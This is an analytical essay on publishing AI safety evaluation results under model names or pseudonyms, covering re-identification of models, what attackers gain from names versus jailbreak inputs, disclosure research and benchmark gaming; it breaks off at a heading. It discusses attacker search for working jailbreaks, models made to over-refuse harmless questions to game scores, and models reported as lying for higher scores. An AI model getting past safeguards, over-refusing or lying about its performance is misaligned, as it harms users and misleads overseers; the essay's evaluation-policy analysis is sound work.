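A reader with a list of candidate models can try to identify an anonymised one by comparing its score with the candidates' named scores on the same test, or by running the test on each candidate. How well this works depends on how much a model's score varies between runs.

The anonymised row with a score of 78 per cent is based on 1,200 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is the square root of 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,200, or about 1.2 percentage points. A reader's own run has about the same error, so the difference between two runs of the same model has a standard error of 1.2 times the square root of 2, or 1.7 points. When the reader tests all five models, Cedar scores near 78, which matches the row. Birch and Dogwood are each seven points away, or about four standard errors. Chance alone would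 produce a gap that large between two runs of the same model less than once in 10,000 times. The reader can match all five rows in this way.

This calculation is cautious in one respect. It assumes that each run uses a new sample of prompts, but a reader who has the original prompts would see less variation.

The reader's grader may differ from the evaluator's, which could shift every score by many points. But if each grader's errors are about the same for all models, the ranking doesn't change, and with five models the ranking is enough to identify them. The reader matches their own highest score to the highest-scoring row and continues down the table.

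With more candidates, the score alone doesn't identify the model. Suppose 100 candidates have true scores spread evenly between 40 and 100. About 11 of them will lie within two standard errors, or 3.4 points, of any given row's score in the middle of the range. If the evaluator publishes only that the row earned a Good, which with the fictional boundaries means between 67 and 89 per cent safe answers, about 37 candidates remain. Coarse grades therefore hide a model's identity much better in a long table than in a short one.

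The evaluator can also keep its test inputs secret so that nobody else can run the same test. Readers may still try a similar public benchmark, but the results will be less reliable because models' rankings often change from one test to another, as they did between Cisco's two sets of attacks. AISI kept its science questions private, but most of its hacking puzzles and some of its harmful questions came from public sets that anyone could run.

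A version of a closed model also becomes harder to identify once its developer withdraws it, because outsiders can no longer run it. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it, so its pseudonym has to withstand attempts at re-identification for as long as people want to identify the model.

A reader who tests a model through a reseller may be testing the wrong one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) measured 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. One endpoint (the address customers send requests to) carried a company's own flagship brand, but its answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of an openly available Qwen model.

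### Profiles across types of harm

Separate scores for each type of harm make matching easier, even though each one is less precise. If a sixth fictional model, Fir, also scores 78 overall, the overall scores can't distinguish it from Cedar. But Cedar gives safe answers to only 50 of the 100 prompts about medical advice, making up for it on other types of harm, while Fir gives 76. That 26-point difference has a standard error of about 6.6, so this column alone is enough to tell which of the two models a row belongs to. A published table with twelve such columns gives the reader twelve chances to find a difference like this.

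MLCommons avoids the problem by giving scores by type of harm only as averages over all the systems.

A profile may also point to a model's family, meaning the models one developer has released under the same brand. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how often models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. Both rates varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between families, even across several generations and sizes. The evidence is thin, because the study covered few generations of each family and the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance). If the pattern holds, a reader could sometimes identify an anonymised model's developer without knowing the version, which may be enough to concern a developer worried about its reputation.

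### Recognising a model by its writing

Transcripts make re-identification much easier. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the correct model from a single answer 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

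Much of what identifies a model is how often it uses particular words. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of every answer, the classifier's accuracy hardly fell. It also stayed above 90 per cent after another AI model had rephrased or translated the answers. Instructing the models to write plain text or to stay under 100 words made little difference. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

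*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions in each of five model families and tested whether they could name the family of the three newer ones. The accuracy of the method from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* fell from over 99 per cent on familiar versions to 72 per cent on new ones, and to 65 per cent when the type of writing changed as well. A new method reached 84 per cent on new versions and 74 per cent when the type of writing also changed. It trains a small language model to imitate each family, then picks the family whose imitation would have been most likely to produce the text. So an anonymised model has some protection if it is too new for anyone to have collected its answers, but a reader could still name its family about three times in four.

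Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tried to remove the clues to a model's identity from its text. They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from one model in each of eight families, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A simple classifier identified the model behind 81 per cent of the raw answers. This fell to 67 per cent after the team cut the opening and closing words and stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation, and to 56 per cent when another model paraphrased each answer in full before the stripping.

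Accuracy also depended on the task and text length. With only 50 words of the paraphrased and stripped text, it was between 22 and 27 per cent. In a test on raw answers to a new set of prompts, it was 95 per cent for arguments and advice but only 36 per cent for rewriting a given text, a task that leaves little room for a model's own style.

These figures are for single answers, but an evaluator that releases its transcripts releases hundreds at once. Suppose it paraphrases and strips 1,200 answers from one model, cuts each to 50 words, and publishes them under one pseudonym. A classifier that is right 22 per cent of the time would attribute about 264 to the true model. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other seven models, each would get about 134, and the true model would stand out clearly. In practice the mistakes would probably fall mostly on a few similar models, so the margin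 would be smaller and the top-ranked model might occasionally be the wrong one. Paraphrasing would therefore probably not protect a complete set of transcripts, though it can protect an isolated quotation.

Readers have a further advantage when a release includes every model's answers to the same prompts. Modarres and colleagues also tried subtracting what all eight answers to a prompt had in common, which left the differences between the models. They treated this as a diagnostic exercise because somebody with a single text doesn't have the other seven answers, but a reader of a full benchmark release would have them. The gain was small, from 81 to 84 per cent on raw text.

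### Anonymous voting sites

Chatbot Arena, the site behind the ranking that MLCommons used, shows users two answers from unnamed models and reveals the names only after they vote for the better one. Anyone who can recognise a model can vote for it dishonestly, so researchers have studied how easy it is to recognise one.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested whether 22 models could be identified from their answers. For each prompt and each target model, the researchers trained a simple detector on word counts from the answers. With the best prompts, it distinguished the target from the other models more than 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. These prompts included requests for harmful help, mathematics and coding prompts, and prompts in some languages other than English. Safety benchmarks consist largely of requests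 for harmful help, so their transcripts may make models easier to identify than ordinary chat does.

A detector that was 95 per cent accurate in testing is less reliable when used to identify an anonymised model from a single answer. Half of the test answers came from the target model, but a reader with 22 equally likely candidates starts with only a 1 in 22 chance that an answer did. Suppose the detector recognises 95 per cent of the target's answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other models' answers. If it flags one answer, the chance that the answer came from the target is only 47.5 per cent. If it flags two answers by the same unnamed model, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to about 94 per cent, and a third flagged answer makes it almost certain.

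Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, tested the newer models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each against 11 others. Given two answers to the same question, their detector correctly identified the target model's answer 89 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the target and the source of the questions. Using word counts alone, accuracy was 63 to 89 per cent. Word counts probably worked better in the earlier study because its researchers trained a separate detector for every prompt, on dozens of answers to that prompt. A reader can do the same with a public safety benchmark by putting each prompt to every candidate model many times. This is impossible with a held-out test set until the evaluator publishes the prompts, which is another reason to withhold them.

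A simpler way to identify a model is to ask it. Developers also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers asked these models who they were and who had trained them, and traced 64 to ten providers, while another 14 remained unidentified. In the 2025 study of voting, the question "Who are you?" revealed the name or developer more than 90 per cent of the time for every model tested, though the answer usually gave the model's family but not its version. Readers of a safety report can't question the models in its tables, but a model may mention its name or developer while refusing a request. An evaluator can delete those mentions before releasing a transcript, but the model's writing style remains.

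### False matches

Most of these studies gave the classifier a fixed list of candidates that always included the right one. Modarres and colleagues point out that in real use the text may come from a model that is not on the list. The classifier will then usually pick the closest match, and the reader may publicly blame the wrong developer. That developer would have trouble proving the mistake unless the evaluator disclosed the key.

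Identification methods can also perform much worse on new data than they did in development. Language models split text into fragments called tokens, and different families split it differently, so the number of tokens that a service reports for a prompt might reveal the model's family. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested this idea. The method was perfect on the data used to develop it. On new data, with the thresholds fixed in advance, it could make a usable comparison for only half of the pairs of models, and among those it recognised half of the related pairs. Evaluators should still delete token counts from any logs they release, since the counts can show that two services process text in nearly the same way. But a reader who claims to have identified a model from such a clue should have to show that the method works on models that were not used to develop it.

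### What competitors already know

A developer that knows its model's score can usually find its row in the results, as Birch's developer did, and any developer can get that score for a public benchmark by running it. Goel and colleagues wrote that they were privately describing the attacks to the owners of the systems they had tested, so those owners at least know that their systems are in the results.

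Identifying one row leaves fewer candidates for the rest. Birch's developer knows its own row, so it has four candidates for each remaining pseudonym. If each model keeps the same pseudonym across all the tests, the developer has to match pseudonyms to models only once. If developers with good scores also announce which rows are theirs, everybody has fewer candidates to consider. After the developers of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood had done so, the last row could only be Elm. A developer that has run the benchmark on its rivals' models doesn't need to wait for announcements, so pseudonyms hide a weak model better from its customers than from its competitors.

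## What does an attacker learn from a published result?

An attacker who can run the same tests as a competitor can also identify the weak model behind a pseudonym. The attacker would also like to know which kinds of harm the model will help with, which methods get past its safeguards, and the exact words that worked, and a pseudonym hides none of these.

### From a name to a working input

An attacker who sees Elm's name and its score of 60 per cent learns which of the five fictional models to try first, but not how to get past its safeguards.

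Scores by type of harm show what a model might be useful for. An attacker who wanted help with chemical weapons and chose Elm for its overall score would have picked the wrong model if none of its failures concerned them. Averages over many models reveal much less. Goel and colleagues reported that, across 39 models, the average share of safe answers about indiscriminate weapons fell from 79.90 to 56.38 per cent under attack. An attacker can conclude that popular open-weight models become less safe on this subject by about as much as on most others, but can't tell which model's safety falls most.

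How much an attacker gains from learning the class of method depends on how precisely the evaluator describes it. An attacker who reads that models are weaker in long conversations than against single prompts still has nearly all the work to do. If the evaluator names a technique that researchers have already published, the attacker only has to look it up. Goel and colleagues used techniques that were already public, but did not name them or cite the papers they came from. An attacker could find the same techniques elsewhere, but the team withheld which ones work best. Two lowered scores a great deal overall, and one had little effect.

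If a published result includes the exact input that worked, an attacker only has to enter it. A full transcript also contains the harmful answer, so the attacker doesn't need a model at all, and the developer can't take the answer back by fixing the model later.

This table shows what an attacker still has to do when an evaluator reports that a jailbreak worked on one of the five models:

| | Jailbreak withheld | Jailbreak published |
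|---|---|---|
| **Models named** | Find a jailbreak that works on Elm | Enter the jailbreak into Elm |
| **Models under pseudonyms** | Find the weak model and a jailbreak that works on it | Enter the jailbreak into each model until one complies |

An attacker who has the jailbreak needs at most five tries to find Elm, so the pseudonym gives almost no protection. If the evaluator withholds the jailbreak, the attacker still has real work to do in both rows. An evaluator can therefore name models and still protect its inputs, as MLCommons does in its finished safety test.

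A pseudonym also makes the middle layers somewhat less useful, because a profile of harms is less help to an attacker who doesn't know which model it describes. But this protection disappears when every model fails, as in AISI's jailbreak test.

### How many tests a name saves

Suppose one of five public models fails, every model takes the same effort to test, and the attacker tries them one at a time in random order. The weak model is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so the attacker needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 tests on average, the last of which is the successful attack. An attacker who knows the weak model's name needs only that last test, so publishing the name saves two tests on average.

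More generally, if f of n models fail, an attacker without names needs (n + 1) / (f + 1) tests on average to reach the first one that does:

| Models available | Models that fail | Average tests without names | Tests that names save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 39 | 6 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 39 | 35 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The last two rows use results from Goel and colleagues. The first counts a model as failing if it lost two grades under attack, and the second if it lost at least one. Losing a grade doesn't mean that a model will help with any particular crime, so these rows are only a rough guide. Still, knowing the models' names helps an attacker least when almost every model fails, which is also when the public has most reason to worry.

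Two tests of a public chatbot might take a few minutes, but they take longer if it is hard to establish that a model's safeguards hold. Suppose Elm's safeguards fail after $100 of attempts and the other four models would withstand $10,000. An attacker who spends up to $10,000 on each model in turn will waste $20,000 on average before reaching Elm, compared with $200 for one who spends $100 on each. The attacker doesn't know in advance that $100 is enough, but can start small and spend more in each round. Differences this large do occur, as in FAR.AI's named ranking, but they make a weak model easy to find for an attacker who searches this way.

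An evaluator that hides the models' names but describes a technique that worked may be revealing the detail that is more useful to an attacker. If an attacker knows of 19 techniques, and only one of them works on only one of the five models, there are 95 combinations, and finding the one that works takes 48 tests on average. Knowing the model reduces this to 10, and knowing the technique reduces it to 3. Real techniques usually work on several models, so both reductions would be smaller.

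In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for the general question of whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway. They count sharing among attackers as one way of getting it. For example, if one person tests the five models and posts the results on a forum, nobody else there has to repeat the tests.

Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should not use the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing as an excuse to publish. They would have researchers ask what policy they would want for the whole field. On that view, an evaluator can argue that naming Elm does little harm because attackers can test Elm themselves, but not because a rival evaluator is likely to name it next month.

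### When a name is worth more than two tests

The estimate assumes that the attacker can access all five models. If developers offer them only to approved customers, the attacker has to pass each developer's checks or steal an account before testing that developer's model. Knowing the model's name still saves the attacker two tests, but each of those might now take weeks and carry a risk of getting caught.

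It also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Anyone can see whether a chatbot refused, but it takes expertise to judge whether its advice on chemistry is correct. A novice who asks five models the same question may get five confident answers, with no way to tell which is right. If an evaluator publishes a ranking of named models by dangerous capability, that novice can rely on the judgement of the experts who marked the answers.

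Such a ranking also shows which model is worth misusing. If Alder has the strongest safeguards and is by far the best at chemistry, an attacker who reads only the safeguard results will choose Elm, but one who also reads the capability results may decide that Alder is worth a much longer effort. The case for withholding names is therefore stronger for dangerous-capability results than for safeguard results, though it is not overwhelming, because attackers can often guess that a leading developer's newest model is the most capable.

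Some attackers can't or won't run their own tests. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most useful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. How much skill that takes depends on what is published. A description of a type of method helps people who can turn it into a working attack. A finished jailbreak takes no skill to use, so it helps almost anyone. A model's name takes no skill to use either, but an unskilled person can do little with it unless the model answers harmful questions asked plainly.

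The model AISI called Green sometimes answered harmful questions asked plainly. Its real name would have been more useful to an unskilled person than the name of a model that failed only under expert attack. But that person could also have easily put the question to several chatbots. A pseudonym therefore mostly protects against people who would act on a headline but wouldn't bother to search. An attacker who can re-identify a model by testing the candidates could have found the weak one the same way without any published table.

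### Attacks after software flaws become public

Software companies and security researchers have argued for decades about whether publishing a flaw helps attackers or defenders more. Several researchers have measured what attackers did after flaws were published. Their results apply only indirectly to AI benchmarks, because a public notice of a software flaw usually names the product and describes the weakness. Such a notice is more like publishing Elm's real name and the method that worked against it than publishing Elm's score.

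Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, computers set up to attract and record attacks. They picked 328 known flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and some had a patch. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328.

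In a simple comparison with secret flaws as the control group, the team concluded that publication adds 0.74 attacks a day on each machine. That figure is wrong because the table records a fall in the average for published flaws, from 2.24 attacks a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, as a rise of 1.96. The daily averages in the same table give an effect of about 0.27 attacks a day. This estimate depends on a very uncertain figure for secret flaws in the first period (2.38, with a standard error of 2.22), and without that period the effect is slightly negative.

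Arora and colleagues estimate that publication adds 0.11 attacks a day, using a regression that allows for lasting differences between the flaws. They got this figure by subtracting one estimate from another and gave no margin of error for it. They also point out that honeypots attract too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones, and that they counted attempts, not damage. The study is weak evidence that publication raises attacks, and it gives no reliable figure for how much.

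Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication of a flaw when there was no patch, and 16 days after when a patch came with the notice. They infer that patches teach attackers about the flaw. A patch can also help attackers because many users are slow to install it.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) found a far larger effect. It used data from 11 million computers running Symantec security software and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

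The size of that increase is hard to interpret, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but afterwards counted detections by anti-virus software, which generally can't recognise an attack on an unknown flaw. The sample is also unusual, since somebody was already exploiting all 18 flaws before they were disclosed. It is more believable that attacks did increase, because the number of different malicious files also rose, by a factor of at least 183. The researchers doubted that repackaging the same attacks could explain so large a rise, and attributed it to other criminals starting to use attacks that were already known to work.

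Arora's team and Bilge and Dumitras compared publication with secrecy. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared telling everybody about a flaw at once with telling the software's maker and security companies first. In a summary on the LSE Business Review blog, they describe a log of 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. When researchers told everybody at once, attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

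Mitra and Ransbotham take the earlier end of the attacks as a sign that defenders reacted faster, since attackers drop a flaw once it stops working. This does not measure defence directly, but it suggests that counting only the attacks just after publication would make immediate disclosure look worse than it was, because the harm comes first. Even if the number of attacks is the same, early ones may do more damage because they reach people who have had no time to prepare. Mitra and Ransbotham also warn that weaker and poorer groups may bear more of the harm.

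### Whether publicity speeds repairs

Evidence that publicity makes companies repair flaws faster is weak. A paper by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang concluded that early disclosure leads software makers to release patches sooner. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed that paper's data, which covered flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those that only the maker knew about. The post suggested that this was because researchers tend to report the most serious flaws privately and makers repair those first.

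The blog then used a statistical model that accounted for severity, and concluded that patches took 35 per cent longer under private disclosure. This appears to be backwards. In a Cox proportional hazards model like this one, a positive coefficient means that the event, here the patch, comes sooner. The coefficient for severity was also positive, which fits the idea that makers repair serious flaws first. Read the same way, the model implies that patches arrived at a rate about 35 per cent higher under private disclosure, consistent with the raw data.

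The model explained only about 15 per cent of the variation, so it doesn't refute the original paper, though it removes one apparent confirmation. Evaluators may find that private reports work about as well as public ones at getting a flaw fixed, at least when the maker knows that publication could follow.

More recent evidence concerns the last layer, the exact means of attack. In *Responsible Exposure?*, the security company Kenna reported from its own study that attackers have an average advantage of 47 days when working attack code appears before the patch. In about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them. Kenna sells tools for managing such flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but the finding is what one would expect if finished attacks save attackers the most work.

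None of these studies isolates the effect of naming a product, because none compared notices that only named the flawed product with notices that only described the flaw. They are therefore better evidence for withholding jailbreaks until the developer has responded than for withholding model names.

### Are AI systems harder to repair than software?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI decided in 2019 to delay releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build such a system anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that openness works in software because of particular features of software. Flaws are plentiful, so an attacker could probably find one without help. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch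 removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users.

Other fields lack these features. In 2003, a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opened every door. There was no cheap remedy, because each building would have had to change its locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw was normal.

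Shevlane and Dafoe argue that in AI the weakness is often in society rather than in a machine. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no company can patch that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to screen private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

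Their argument is about research that gives people a new ability, such as imitating voices. It applies less well to a failed safeguard test, because the developer can change the product that has the weakness. It applies better to dangerous-capability results. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the defences that matter are vaccines and hospitals, which take much longer to improve than a chatbot.

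For safeguards, the paper's two questions about defence are the useful part: does an effective repair exist, and how easily does it spread? When a developer runs the model on its own computers, a repair can reach every user at once, as it does on a website. This is better than ordinary software in one respect, because the person misusing the model is a customer of the service and can't decline the update.

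An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using a published jailbreak on that copy, even if the developer fixes later versions. But the attacker may also be able to remove the safeguards entirely through further training, so the published jailbreak adds less than it first seems to.

It is harder to say whether an effective repair exists. According to a forthcoming update to an international standard on AI terminology, quoted by Goel and colleagues, developers can make jailbreaks rarer and less harmful but can't prevent them altogether. Goel and colleagues also write that frontier developers may fix individual jailbreaks quickly while people go on finding new ones "at an alarming rate". They give no repair times to support the claim about quick fixes.

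Other results from 2025 and 2026 show that developers can at least make jailbreaks much harder. The fortyfold increase in effort that AISI measured and the wide gap in FAR.AI's ranking both count against a general claim that safeguards are beyond repair. However, both results compare finished models and don't measure the time between a report of a failure and its repair, which a fair comparison with software patches would need.

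A repair may also be narrow. If Elm's developer blocks only the input that an evaluator reported, that input is no longer useful to attackers, but the method behind it may still work with different words. A description of the method then stays useful until the developer strengthens the whole safeguard, perhaps only in the next model. Shevlane and Dafoe's worry is therefore more justified for descriptions of methods than for single inputs that the developer of a hosted model has already blocked. It is least justified for the name and score alone, because a change to the model can make both out of date and neither shows an attacker how to get past the safeguard.

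## Does naming models make developers improve them?

A model's name and score are of limited use to an attacker, so the case for publishing them depends largely on whether doing so helps. The main argument is that it makes developers improve weak models, because outsiders can only press a company if they know which one is responsible. A buyer who sees Elm's 60 per cent can switch to another model or make a renewal depend on stronger safeguards. A regulator can demand an explanation, and the developer's own staff can ask their managers why a rival did better. Journalists can also spread the result to people who don't read benchmark reports. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, told general readers which models had done badly in one of Gray Swan's tests, and those readers could not have acted on the results if the models had only been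 numbered.

An evaluator can send a developer its model's results privately, as AISI did, so the developer can learn that its model is weak without being publicly named. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) sets out three ways a performance report might lead a hospital to improve. Feedback alone may be enough if the staff care about professional standards. The hospital may also act because it fears losing patients or damaging its reputation. Feedback works as well with a pseudonym as with a name, so the value of naming depends on how much the fear of losing customers or reputation adds to the effect of feedback.

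Nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled experiment with AI safety benchmarks. The closest studies concern face-analysis software and hospitals.

### Face-analysis companies named in an audit

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies they tested, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, and reported far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three companies' products in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

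All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.37 and 22.50 per cent for darker-skinned women.

The named companies probably did respond to the audit. Their products improved quickly, and improved most for the group the audit had highlighted, which general progress in the technology would not easily explain. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same audit and checked their own products for the same fault, but if they did, they hadn't fixed it by August. This suggests that a company may ignore a warning about its whole industry until somebody tests its own product, which would be an argument against publishing only averages.

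The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks, because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos. Those two products might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The study also covered only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of feedback. The auditors sent the named companies their results directly as well as publishing them, so private feedback alone might have had some of the same effect. The companies also knew which test they had failed and could have tuned their products to it. A second test with new photographs would have shown whether the improvement extended beyond the original test.

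### Hospitals with public and private reports

A study of Wisconsin hospitals comes closer to the choice between named and restricted results, because some hospitals received public scores and others only private ones. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published *QualityCounts*, a report that compared 24 named hospitals by their rates of death and complications and listed the best first. The Alliance inserted the report into the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes. Researchers then randomly assigned the state's 98 other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

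About nine months later, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve. The team then checked the hospitals' actual results over the two years after the report. These were the main differences:

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
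| Average number of improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care that still scored low two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | just under two-thirds of 12 |

The figures are most striking for bleeding, which hospitals considered a major cause of their low maternity scores. Hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own performance as those in the public report, but far fewer were trying to reduce bleeding.

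Other explanations are possible. The 24 hospitals in the public report were not randomly selected; they were in the Alliance's area, and its earlier campaigns may have made them more responsive. The team also had no record of what the hospitals were doing before the report and relied on the hospitals' own accounts. The private reports contained less information about other hospitals' performance, so some of the difference might come from comparison with peers instead of publicity. An evaluator could provide that comparison without naming anyone, by publishing an anonymised table and telling each developer which row is its own.

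The results after two years don't depend on hospitals' own accounts, but they come from very few hospitals. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the public and private groups about 3 times in 100, by an exact test on the counts in the table. If one more of the eight low scorers in the public report had stayed low, that figure would have been about 9 in 100.

Hibbard and colleagues also ran an analysis of all the hospitals that adjusted for their size and for differences in how much their scores varied. Both the public and the private group improved more than the hospitals with no report, but they did not differ significantly from each other. When the team left out one large hospital in the public group that had got worse, the public group again improved more than the private group. This result is weak evidence because the hospital was excluded for its score. The study therefore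 gives good evidence that some kind of report helps, but only moderate evidence that a public report helps more than a private one.

Other research also suggests that public reporting at least increases effort to improve. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, counted nearly a dozen studies of whether public reporting stimulates work on quality, and found that it did fairly consistently. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-care foundation, describes a later Wisconsin scheme in which groups of doctors improved on many of the measures they reported publicly, including breast cancer screening. The groups could act on only some of the measures, so they had to choose which ones to work on.

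### Reputation mattered more than customers

Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before the report and the year after, and found no shift of patients towards higher-scoring hospitals. Among people who had come across the report, only 4 per cent had used it to choose or recommend a hospital within about two months, and 10 per cent within two years. But almost half had talked to somebody about it over those two years. Before the report, 40 per cent of those surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Among people who had come across the report, 63 per cent could do so just afterwards, and 46 per cent still could two years later.

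Managers at the named hospitals had expected this. They thought the report would affect their public image but not their share of patients. A safety ranking could therefore influence developers who care about their public image, even if few customers read it.

Customers may matter more for AI developers than they did for these hospitals. Most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals would have had to change doctors too. A business that uses a model through an API can often switch to a rival's model more easily, although it may have built and tested its product around the old one.

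The researchers thought the report worked partly because it reached a large audience, made the best and worst hospitals obvious, and led hospitals to expect another. The Alliance never published a second report, so hospitals may only have needed to expect one. A named AI result in the appendix of a technical paper would meet none of these conditions.

Being named also made hospitals more critical of the data. People at the named hospitals rated its validity at 2.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.6 at hospitals that received private reports. Hibbard and colleagues found that the named hospitals with the lowest maternity scores had the lowest opinion of the data. An evaluator should expect the same from AI developers, whose complaints may reflect their scores more than any fault in the benchmark. Some complaints will still be justified, and the grader's error rates are better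 evidence of that than the strength of a developer's objections.

### Improving the score instead of the model

Publishing a score can also lead people to improve it in ways that don't help anyone. In the early 1990s, for example, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national data on elderly heart patients to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They concluded that publishing the rates led doctors and hospitals to avoid operating on sicker patients. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but overall, treatment cost more and health outcomes were worse, especially for the sickest.

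The published death rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. A surgeon can therefore improve a published record by turning away patients who seem sicker than the adjustment accounts for.

An AI developer can do something similar by making its model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. A nurse who asks what dose of a medicine would be lethal gets no answer, but the model gets full marks on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests. Evaluators can guard against this by also including harmless questions, as does XSTest, one of the five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark.

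Developers can also choose which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers, let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 such versions to Meta and ten to Google. Chatbot Arena doesn't rank models by safety, but the same problem could arise on any leaderboard that lets developers withdraw results.

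To see how much this helps, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, but a developer that could discard the lower score would have gained four places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

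The study is less clear about how much a developer gains from testing many versions. It reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, although the gain should grow with the number of versions. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their motives.

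Luck adds less to a developer's best score when the test is larger. Suppose Elm's developer submits ten identical copies, and the evaluator tests each on 1,200 fresh prompts. If Elm's true score is 60 per cent, each measured score has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the best of the ten is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true score. The developer could expect to publish a score of about 62, still far behind Dogwood's 71. For a single type of harm with 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.9 points and the expected gain is 7.5 points, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring models in the table.

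Training on similar questions can raise a score much further. The researchers trained a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the share of comparisons the model won from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but improved its performance on other tasks little. A held-out test set makes this harder, but a developer allowed to submit many versions can still learn which kinds of answers score well.

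The code names on Chatbot Arena made selective publication easier. If Meta's name had appeared beside all 27 versions from the start, anyone could have counted how many it dropped. The researchers recommend that the site permanently publish the score of every version submitted and limit how many a developer can test at once. A safety evaluator could adopt the same rules and still use pseudonyms before a model's release, as long as it published the names later.

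### What low-ranked AI developers have done

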